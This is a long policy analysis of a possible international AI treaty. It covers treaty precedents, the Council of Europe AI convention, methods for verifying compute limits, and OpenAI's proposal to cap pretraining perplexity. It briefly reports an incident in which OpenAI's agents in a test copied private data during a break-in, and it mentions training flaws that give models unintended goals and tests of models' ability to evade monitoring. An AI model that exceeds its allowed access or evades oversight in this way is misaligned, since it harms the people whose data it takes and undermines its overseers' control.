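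Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus, and the new limits bind everyone six months later without another round of ratification. In 1990 they used this procedure to turn a plan to halve production of the main chemicals into a plan to end it by 2000. An AI treaty could let members lower a compute threshold in the same way, but if only the United States and China were voting, a two-thirds majority would require both to agree.

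How long a signed treaty takes to enter into force depends heavily on which countries must ratify it. The 1963 test ban required ratification only by the three countries that drafted it, and it took effect in about two months. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China, and is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. Governments can also agree to apply a treaty before it formally binds them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 never fully entered into force, but its members applied it provisionally until the WTO took over in 1995.

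### The AI treaty that already exists

The Council of Europe's (2024) convention covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party (a state that has ratified it, or the EU) must take measures to protect privacy and elections. People must get enough information to contest a decision that relied heavily on AI, and they must be able to complain to an authority. Parties must also assess and reduce risks, including by requiring tests before a system's first use "where appropriate". They must consider a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they find incompatible with human rights, but a government could comply by considering a ban and deciding against it.

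The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. A party must also "address risks and impacts" from other private activity, including most frontier development, in line with the convention's purpose, but it can choose how. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, lists three such choices. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". Parties can change their declarations at any time.

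Stoyanova found that the drafters reduced the level of protection during the negotiations, partly by deciding to regulate private actors only indirectly. They had chosen a framework of broad principles because detailed rules seemed premature and might obstruct innovation, and because more states would be willing to join. She argues that abstract wording doesn't necessarily weaken the obligations, since human rights law can give it content. That is plausible in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other treaties. But the court has no jurisdiction over the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

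The convention also has several large exemptions. A party doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, provided these still respect international law. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all, in line with the Council of Europe's statute (European Commission, 2025). Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law called the principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" (quoted in SecurityWeek). *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) warned that the lack of clarity is more serious because private companies do so much of the work on AI.

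Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, but only if the testing could not interfere with human rights. The test that led to the July break-in may not have qualified, because OpenAI's agents copied private data and a court could reasonably find that this put people's privacy at risk. Even exempt research falls under a duty to exchange relevant information about risks, again "as appropriate". If the convention had been in force for both the United States and the EU, the US government would have had at least a weak legal obligation to share what it knew.

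Sharing information about a dangerous test doesn't limit which models a company may train. The convention has no compute threshold, licensing system or limit on how capable a model may be.

The convention doesn't bind anyone yet, either. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories: fifteen members of the Council of Europe, the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. The United States signed on the first day, under Biden, but only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to Overheid.nl. Five signatories must ratify, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, and none of its member countries has signed separately. Once enough signatories have ratified, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. If the other four ratifications had all arrived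 on 5 December 2026, it would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

China could not join at that point even if it wanted to. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside countries that helped draft the convention may sign it. Other countries have to wait until it is in force and then get the consent of every party.

A party that breaks the convention faces few consequences, because the convention relies on reporting and oversight rather than penalties. Each party must set up its own oversight body and report to the other parties within two years, then periodically. If one party complains about another, the two settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A party can also withdraw with little more than three months' notice. Similar treaties have a discouraging record.

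### What studies of past treaties found

Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Toronto, led a ten-year project on whether treaties achieve their aims. He and his colleagues published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties, his co-author Mathieu Poirier told the magazine Nautilus in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

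The original studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). If one study finds that a treaty raised trade by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5, its Z-statistic is 4. If another finds that a treaty cut arms sales by 40%, with a standard error of 25, its Z-statistic is only 1.6. The second effect is twenty times as large, but the first is much less likely to be due to chance.

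Researchers found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended direction, and some countries did worse after joining. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and the trade agreement GATT with less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

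The team compared treaties outside trade and finance by four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan the team published in advance, listed a comparison by enforcement, so the team did not choose it after seeing the data.

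Judging by the race game from the treaty debate, oversight might achieve little without penalties. Better oversight raises p, the chance of getting caught, but if the penalty F is zero, the expected penalty pF is also zero, even when inspectors catch every cheat. Bad publicity is a small penalty that may deter a government that cares about its reputation, but it is unlikely to deter one that expects to gain a military lead. This is a problem for the conditional AI safety treaty, which specifies audits but no penalties.

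The results are weaker evidence against an AI treaty than the headline finding suggests. Trade economists can study thousands of pairs of countries over many years, while security researchers have only a few wars and weapons programmes to count. A security treaty could therefore do a lot of good without producing a high Z-statistic. The 53 treaties are also a tiny share of the more than 250,000 in existence, and researchers chose them for their own reasons.

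Enforcement may also be as much a sign of a serious treaty as a cause of its success, because governments that intend to keep their promises have less reason to object to penalties. Adding a penalty to an AI treaty might therefore only deter less committed governments from signing. Poirier and Hoffman's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that, outside trade and finance, treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

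The Montreal Protocol fits their findings on enforcement, even though environmental treaties did badly as a group. It barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so countries that stayed out would lose customers. Countries have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. Belfield's plan to cut off chip supplies uses a similar penalty. Losing access to chips would be harsher for most countries, because advanced chips are far harder to make than ozone-depleting chemicals.

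Treaties negotiated by smaller groups did better, and Poirier put the best size at fewer than about five countries. This finding may not apply to a treaty between only the US and China, because the team studied only treaties with more than two members. The advantage of small groups may also partly reflect the better results of trade treaties, since organisations like the OECD negotiate mainly economic agreements.

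The studies also found the largest effects when they measured from signature, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. Or governments may change their laws before they ratify, so that a study that starts counting later misses the improvement. If either explanation is right, the slow ratification of the Council of Europe convention matters less than it seems. The American signature is hardly encouraging, though, because two years later a different president told the UN that he rejected any global control of AI.

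### Chemical weapons with inspectors, biological weapons without

Comparing the two weapons conventions comes closest to testing what inspections add, because both ban a whole class of weapons and most countries belong to both.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took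 effect.

Governments later tried to add inspections. They negotiated from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and military secrets at risk. AI companies would probably also object that inspections put secrets at risk.

The Chemical Weapons Convention created a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects military sites and chemical plants. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, and inspectors had verified the destruction. The United States finished last, eleven years after the final deadline.

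Inspections did not stop all cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus nearly led to American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a small penalty for a government fighting for survival. Any member can request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first quarter-century. Governments have been too cautious to use this right, so it adds little to p.

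It is hard to say how much of the difference between the two conventions comes from inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and Washington and Moscow had already agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons before it opened for signature. Biological weapons are also easier to hide, because they can be grown in a small laboratory with the same equipment used to make vaccines. Still, the Soviet programme is good evidence that a major power will sign a ban it has no intention of keeping if it expects nobody to find out. An AI treaty without a way to detect cheating would tempt both sides to do the same, and each would know the other was tempted.

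Frontier AI has something in common with both kinds of weapon. Like chemical weapons production, large training runs need industrial facilities. Improving algorithms needs little more than researchers and modest hardware, and would be about as easy to hide as a small laboratory. A treaty that limited both activities would probably work better for large training runs than for algorithm research.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

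The nuclear precedents have influenced AI proposals the most. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from them. Hatz argues that the differences between the two technologies, which critics often cite to dismiss the analogy, can be instructive, since it is useful to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

| Point | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Does the analogy hold? |
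|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips from very few makers | Mostly, but chips aren't radioactive and are harder to detect |
| Copying | Each bomb needs more material | Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a copy | No |
| Developers | Governments | Mainly companies | Partly, since governments can regulate companies |
| Civilian use | Power stations don't need bombs | The same model can help a hospital or a hacker | Weakly |
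| Agreement on the danger | Broad after Hiroshima | Experts and governments disagree | No |
| Pace | Over two decades from the first bombs to the NPT | New frontier models every few months | No |
| Balance of power | By the 1960s, each superpower could devastate the other | One country is confident of its lead | Only for the 1940s |

Supporters of a treaty care most about the similarity in inputs, because it gives inspectors something physical to look for. But model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied, which limits what inspectors could achieve. The IAEA can account for uranium after someone has enriched it, but no agency could recall a model's weights once they had spread. Controls on AI would therefore have to work before or during training, or at least before anyone outside the developer obtained the weights.

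The NPT is also a poor model for a cap because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and was meant to stop everyone else from acquiring them, whereas a cap would mainly restrict the two leaders. The American-Soviet agreements of 1972 are a closer model. They took two and a half years to negotiate, about as long as the NPT, and the two sides relied on satellites instead of inspectors to check compliance. But the agreement on offensive missiles only froze the number of launchers, and both countries went on adding warheads to the missiles they had. Companies under a compute cap would likewise have reason to put their effort into better algorithms.

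It is unclear whether the NPT worked. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2020, fifty years after the treaty took effect, nine had them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that the data can't show whether the treaty kept countries from building a bomb or mainly attracted those that weren't planning to. Nuclear programmes are secret, and there are too few cases for statistics to settle the question. American security guarantees probably also persuaded some allies that they didn't need their own weapons.

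The most ambitious attempt to control nuclear technology came much earlier, and it failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN under which an international authority would control the world's uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and was already developing its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

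Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their view, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop further proliferation. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, point to other causes of the failure as well: growing Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. They also think the plan got as far as it did because the bomb had briefly made radical ideas respectable. Nothing in AI has had a comparable effect so far.

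Beijing could see a compute cap much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, especially if American companies kept the best existing models and Washington kept its chip controls. Treaty supporters can argue from the same years that a country refusing a treaty because it is ahead may soon lose its lead. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, partly because Soviet spies had got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Ord, another of the researchers Hatz covers, expects key AI ideas to leak at a similar rate even under wartime levels of security.

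MIRI's draft avoids part of Baruch's problem, since the United States and China would stop large training runs together and both would have a veto. But Baruch had good reason to oppose the veto, because a country that can block its own punishment has little to fear from it. The United States and the Soviet Union never found a penalty that both would accept. In their later arms agreements, each relied mainly on its ability to build more weapons if the other cheated. With AI, the same threat would deter cheating only if the country being cheated found out early enough to catch up.

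## Whether compliance with an AI treaty can be verified

Verification, or checking that the parties to a treaty are keeping it, has to be quick as well as accurate, because a country can respond to a rival's secret training run only if it finds out during the run or soon afterwards. To check a treaty that limits training, inspectors would need to know who holds advanced chips, where those chips run, how much training they have done and what the resulting model can do. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, but a model's abilities are harder to check because inspectors would need access to the model itself, which a developer may guard more closely than anything else it owns.

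### How the limit changes the search

The difficulty depends heavily on where a treaty sets its limit. Take a chip that can do 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can do. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose this one achieves 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 96 days on 30,000 chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundredth as much work, so 300 chips could finish it in the same 96 days, and 30,000 could finish it in 23 hours.

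| Limit (FLOP) | Where it appears | Chips that reach it in 96 days | Time on 30,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Belfield's plan | 30,000 | 96 days |
| 10^25 | EU's AI Act | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 10^24 | Ban in MIRI's draft | 300 | 23 hours |
| 10^23 | Draft that reserves larger runs for a joint laboratory | 30 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 10^22 | Approval rule in MIRI's draft | 3 | 14 minutes |
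| 10^21 | Miotti's 2023 cap | 1, in only 29 days | 83 seconds |

If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 30,000 chips use 42 megawatts and fill a large industrial building, while 300 use 0.4 megawatts and fit in one room. If the limit were 10^21 FLOP, a single chip could break it in a month, so inspectors would have to watch nearly every advanced chip in the world.

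MIRI's draft treaty reduces the verification work by leaving clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen of these chips would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which training is banned, so the exemption does little to weaken the ban. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP, the level at which developers need approval, in 18 days.

### The methods and how ready they are

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the maturity of 20 hardware measures, from cloud companies' billing records to remote off-switches. The ratings, from most to least mature, were deployable now, near-term (some engineering but no new research), research and development, and speculative. Ansari found that the measures a treaty would need most are the least mature.

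| Method | What it shows | Secrets at risk | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | How much computing power companies and armies have | Near-term |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Sites of data centres | Near-term |
| Energy and satellite data | Where large clusters run | Few | Deployable for rough detection |
| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a site has and how they connect | Layout and equipment, and possibly code | Deployable |
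| On-chip metering | How much computing a chip has done | Little beyond the total | Research and development |
| Proof of training | How a developer trained a declared model | Weights and training data | Research and development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects that instruments miss | Anything the person knows | Usable now, but outside Ansari's hardware ratings |

### Finding the chips

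A registry would give each advanced chip an identity at the factory and record every sale and move until the chip is destroyed. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants made such chips, so officials would have few places to watch. Their main problem would be chips that left the plants before the registry began. A country could declare most of its stock, keep the rest in a warehouse, and enter the treaty with a secret cluster. Analysts can already use customs records to help trace smuggled chips.

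Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply but not speed it up, so the chip cannot appear nearer than it is unless someone has copied the secret key that identifies it. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years, which governments could afford to try before they agree on anything else.

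Governments can gather satellite images without anyone's permission, as Washington and Moscow did to count each other's missiles. Infrared cameras can pick up the heat from an undeclared data centre, and electricity records give a rough idea of how much computing it does. But weather forecasters and drug companies also run large computers day and night, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies such work as AI training. Small training runs would also be hard to detect. Ansari cites the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, as an example of a distinctive power profile. It used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would be easy to hide in an ordinary factory.

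### Finding out what the chips did

Inspectors need no new technology to count chips, trace cables, read electricity meters and seal equipment that is supposed to stay off. But they can't tell from looking at a chip what it computed last week, and a monthly visit could miss a run that lasted 23 hours. The strictest inspections, with short notice, hardware testing and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible, according to a study that Ansari reviews. Governments may also be reluctant to request surprise visits, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been since it took effect.

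Between inspections, software could monitor a cluster's power use and network traffic for signs of AI training. Researchers have built classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, but they tested them on users who were not trying to hide it. Even without evasion, most flagged jobs could be innocent. If 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs are secret training runs, and the software classifies both secret and innocent jobs correctly 95% of the time, it flags nine or ten secret runs and about 50 innocent jobs. Inspectors would then need a way to clear the innocent jobs without reading everyone's code.

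A meter inside an AI chip could count operations as they happen. In one design, engineers spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, so that a cheat has no single part to attack. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only half a per cent of the transistors on an H100. In another design, a separate processor in a tamper-proof case checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat.

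A meter would reveal little beyond a chip's total use, which should appeal to companies with secrets. However, the total doesn't show whether the chip was training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Several designs would also let an outside authority shut the chip down, and few governments would give a rival that power. Since American companies design the leading chips, China would want to be sure that the meter did nothing else. Publishing the meter's design would help, though China would still have to check that the factory had followed it.

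Proof of training lets an inspector check a developer's account of a training run, which a meter cannot do. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights and records the data used between each copy and the next. The inspector repeats a random sample of these segments and checks that each one reproduces the next saved copy. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 20. The inspector has about a 64% chance of finding at least one false segment by repeating 50, and about an 88% chance by repeating 100.

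The checking takes a lot of computing. Repeating 5% of a 10^26 FLOP run takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1,500 chips running for 96 days. That is five times the computing MIRI's draft would let anyone use for a training run. The checking also exposes the developer's most valuable secrets to the inspector. Mathematicians can prove a statement without revealing anything else, but such proofs take too much computing at this scale. One proposal is therefore that the two sides build a neutral cluster they both trust and do the checking there. Nobody has yet shown that these protocols are both secure and efficient.

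Even a perfect proof would cover only the training that a developer discloses. To rule out secret runs, inspectors would have to account for all the work that the chips could have done, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. At the rate used above, 30,000 chips do about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the records leave 1% of that unexplained, the gap is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too small for a run above a limit of 10^26 but enough for three runs above MIRI's limit of 10^24.

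### People who talk

Inspectors can also interview people who work on AI, and those people can come forward themselves. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet biological weapons institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme that no inspector had discovered. Its secret expansion under Biopreparat had begun about fifteen years earlier. A frontier AI project also depends on many people who could easily find work elsewhere. If each of 200 staff has a 1% chance of reporting a secret run, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. With a team of ten, it is under 10%. A low limit is therefore harder to verify, because breaking it takes fewer people as well as a smaller cluster.

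In practice, people don't decide independently whether to report violations. A government could choose loyal staff, watch them closely and threaten their families, and this would be easier in China than in California. Interviews have similar problems. When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, many scientists refused to speak without an official present or a tape recorder running. Their fear made Iraq look guilty, although it turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons. A treaty could protect whistleblowers and let them take their families abroad, but it would also have to stop them from passing trade secrets to a competitor.

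### What inspectors could check today

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop metering, and another four years to put enough of the new chips into use. If they had started in December 2026, inspectors could begin relying on meters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that this may be too late, because governments can impose meters on the whole world only while a few companies make the chips, and China is trying to end that concentration.

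Meters can be useful even if they aren't tamper-proof. Ansari argues for tamper-evident equipment, such as a meter with a seal that breaks when someone opens it. A broken seal wouldn't prove that a country had trained an illegal model, but it would give others a reason to demand an explanation while they could still act.

Governments could already verify compliance with a limit on training runs near 10^26 FLOP fairly well. A secret run of that size would take tens of thousands of chips, tens of megawatts and probably hundreds of people, any of which could alert inspectors. Existing methods aren't nearly good enough to verify a limit of 10^24 FLOP. A treaty deters cheating only if the chance of detection times the penalty outweighs the gain, so a government that signed the stricter treaty now would need to threaten much harsher penalties.

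### Why a fixed limit ages

The limit that inspectors can check may no longer cover the models that matter. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Belfield's original threshold would have missed them. Better algorithms had let Anthropic make stronger models without the enormous training runs that outsiders assumed.

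At Scher and colleagues' rate of threefold improvement a year, the compute needed for training would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls faster, about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 two years later. Costs also fall when chips get cheaper, so the compute needed for training may be falling more slowly than costs. If training did become 13 times more efficient each year, a hundredfold drop would take less than 22 months.

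Negotiators could keep lowering the limit. Under Miotti's 2023 proposal, governments would review it in Geneva at least once a year, and Scholefield and colleagues cite other researchers who propose a review every couple of months. But each time the limit falls by a factor of ten, inspectors have to find clusters a tenth of the size. At a threefold improvement a year, that happens about every two years. Governments could check compliance from the air at first, but within a decade they would have no reliable way to check it.

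Developers can also make models more capable without a large training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most rules for frontier AI assumed progress would come from larger training runs, while companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model uses more compute when it answers a question. A developer might also build on an existing model, copy abilities from a larger one, or divide the work among several companies or countries. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. Those models are small, but the method weakens any verification system that relies on finding large buildings.

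### Limiting ability instead of compute

A treaty could avoid some of these problems by limiting what models can do. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Eight days later, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

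Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of writing and code. The model reads a text it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N, and perplexity = e^loss.

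A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but admits to not knowing what these will be. Under the proposed limits, developers would agree not to pass a certain score until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

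A limit on pretraining loss has two advantages over a limit on compute. When a better algorithm makes pretraining more efficient, the loss falls and the model comes closer to the limit, so negotiators don't have to revise the limit. It also doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which dangerous abilities to test for. But the proposal lacks details that a treaty would need. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it or what would happen to one that didn't.

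Negotiators would have to set that limit quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A limit set 0.02 below the best model's loss would have lasted almost eleven months at the old rate but would last less than seven weeks at the new one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI concedes its test data are limited.

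### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A limit on pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, to teach it to write code and solve problems. In the figures Kaplan used, which Faisal lists, three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed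 the more capable o3. Mowshowitz found the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost three years apart, with little difference in pretraining.

A limit on perplexity might still slow progress considerably. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If frontier developers followed the same pattern, a year's progress would take about two years under a limit. But they might progress faster than that, because they would put more money into the kinds of training that remained legal. Kaplan also sees a danger in this shift. Reinforcement learning may be more likely to give models unintended goals, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to a Chinese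 report on the post, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Developers could also easily make their scores look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives Z zero probability and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An auditor would spot that trick immediately, but subtler ones might pass. Even honest developers' scores can't be compared directly, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. A passage with a total loss of 90 scores 0.90 if it is divided into 100 tokens and 0.69 if it is divided into 130. Scoring per character on a shared set of texts would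 solve most of this, and Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily assemble one. That body would have to keep the texts secret, or developers could train on them.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, as a first standard that governments or companies could improve. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better algorithms under the limit, and that a developer that later broke it could catch up very quickly by using them all at once. Under a treaty, this would give other countries less time to respond. MIRI's draft tries to prevent it by restricting research, the activity inspectors would find hardest to see.

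Kaplan would have independent auditors work inside the companies and measure a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures track the danger more directly than compute or perplexity do, but they are harder to interpret. A researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues notes that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. The measures also require far more trust. An American company might accept American auditors, but under a treaty China and the United States would each want their own people to examine the other's models. Neither country can test a model that it doesn't know exists, so inspectors would still have to count chips and watch power use even if the treaty limited only what models could do.

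## How technical standards come to bind companies

Developers can follow a technical standard without letting a rival country's inspectors into their data centres, so standards avoid the hardest problem with a treaty. But a standard constrains developers only when a law, trade rule, customer or court gives them a reason to comply, and only on the subjects its drafters chose to cover.

### From proposal to publication

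ISO and IEC set up SC 42, their joint committee on AI, in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies. The American one, ANSI, is a private organisation, while China's is part of the government. Participating members must vote, and observers can follow the work and comment.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member suggests a standard | Two thirds of the participating members that vote, with at least five promising experts |
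| Working draft | Experts write the text in a working group | Agreement in the group |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments | Consensus among participating members |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment for 12 weeks | Two thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | National bodies vote yes or no for eight weeks | The same majorities |
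| Publication | ISO and IEC sell the standard | Members review it at least every five years |

Consensus here means that no important group keeps opposing the text on a substantial point, which doesn't require unanimity. The committee can skip the final vote if the enquiry leads to no technical changes.

Each country has one vote, and abstentions don't count. If only 30 participating members vote, 20 votes in favour would meet the two-thirds rule, but the draft would still fail because the ten against would exceed the limit of one quarter of the total. It would need 23 votes in favour, so eight countries could stop it. The United States and China couldn't do that by themselves, but a group of European countries could.

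Experts nominated by the national bodies write the text. In the working group they speak for themselves, although their employers usually pay for their time. Many work for technology companies or consultancies, and others work for universities and ministries.

ISO normally allows up to three years between approving a project and publishing the standard. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI systems, came out in December 2023, six years after the SC 42 committee began. The committee first had to agree on what its terms meant, and published that vocabulary in July 2022. ChatGPT appeared four months later, so the committee probably wrote much of ISO/IEC 42001 before most people had used a chatbot of that kind.

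### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

A company that wants a certificate must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, decide how to reduce those risks, and put named staff in charge. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. The company may leave out a control if it explains why.

An outside auditor first reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what its documents require. The auditor returns every year, and the certificate expires after three. In 2025, ISO and IEC added rules on auditors' competence.

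Suppose a developer tests each model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and decides for itself what score is too high. The auditor would check that someone is responsible for the test and that staff ran it and acted on the result, but wouldn't have to repeat the test or judge whether the limit is sensible. A certificate is therefore evidence that the company follows its procedures, but the company could still build a dangerous model. The company also chooses which activities the certificate covers, so it could include a chatbot and leave out the research laboratory.

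Critics can fairly call this box-ticking, especially as companies choose and pay their auditors. But a company that ignores its own procedures leaves records that a regulator or court can use later, and a manager who has signed a risk assessment will find it harder to claim ignorance. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. For a frontier developer, the audit is cheap compared with a training run, so a certificate shows little about how much the developer would give up for safety.

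### Laws that presume compliance

The EU has the most direct way of giving standards legal force. Since 1985, many of its product laws have set general requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, usually CEN and CENELEC, for a standard. Their experts write it, and the Commission checks it against the law. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard are then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

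A law can give companies that follow a technical standard a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator has to show that something is wrong. Companies may comply in some other way, but they then have to show that their own method is good enough. Most would prefer to leave the burden of proof with the regulator, so a standard that remains formally voluntary can become the normal way to comply.

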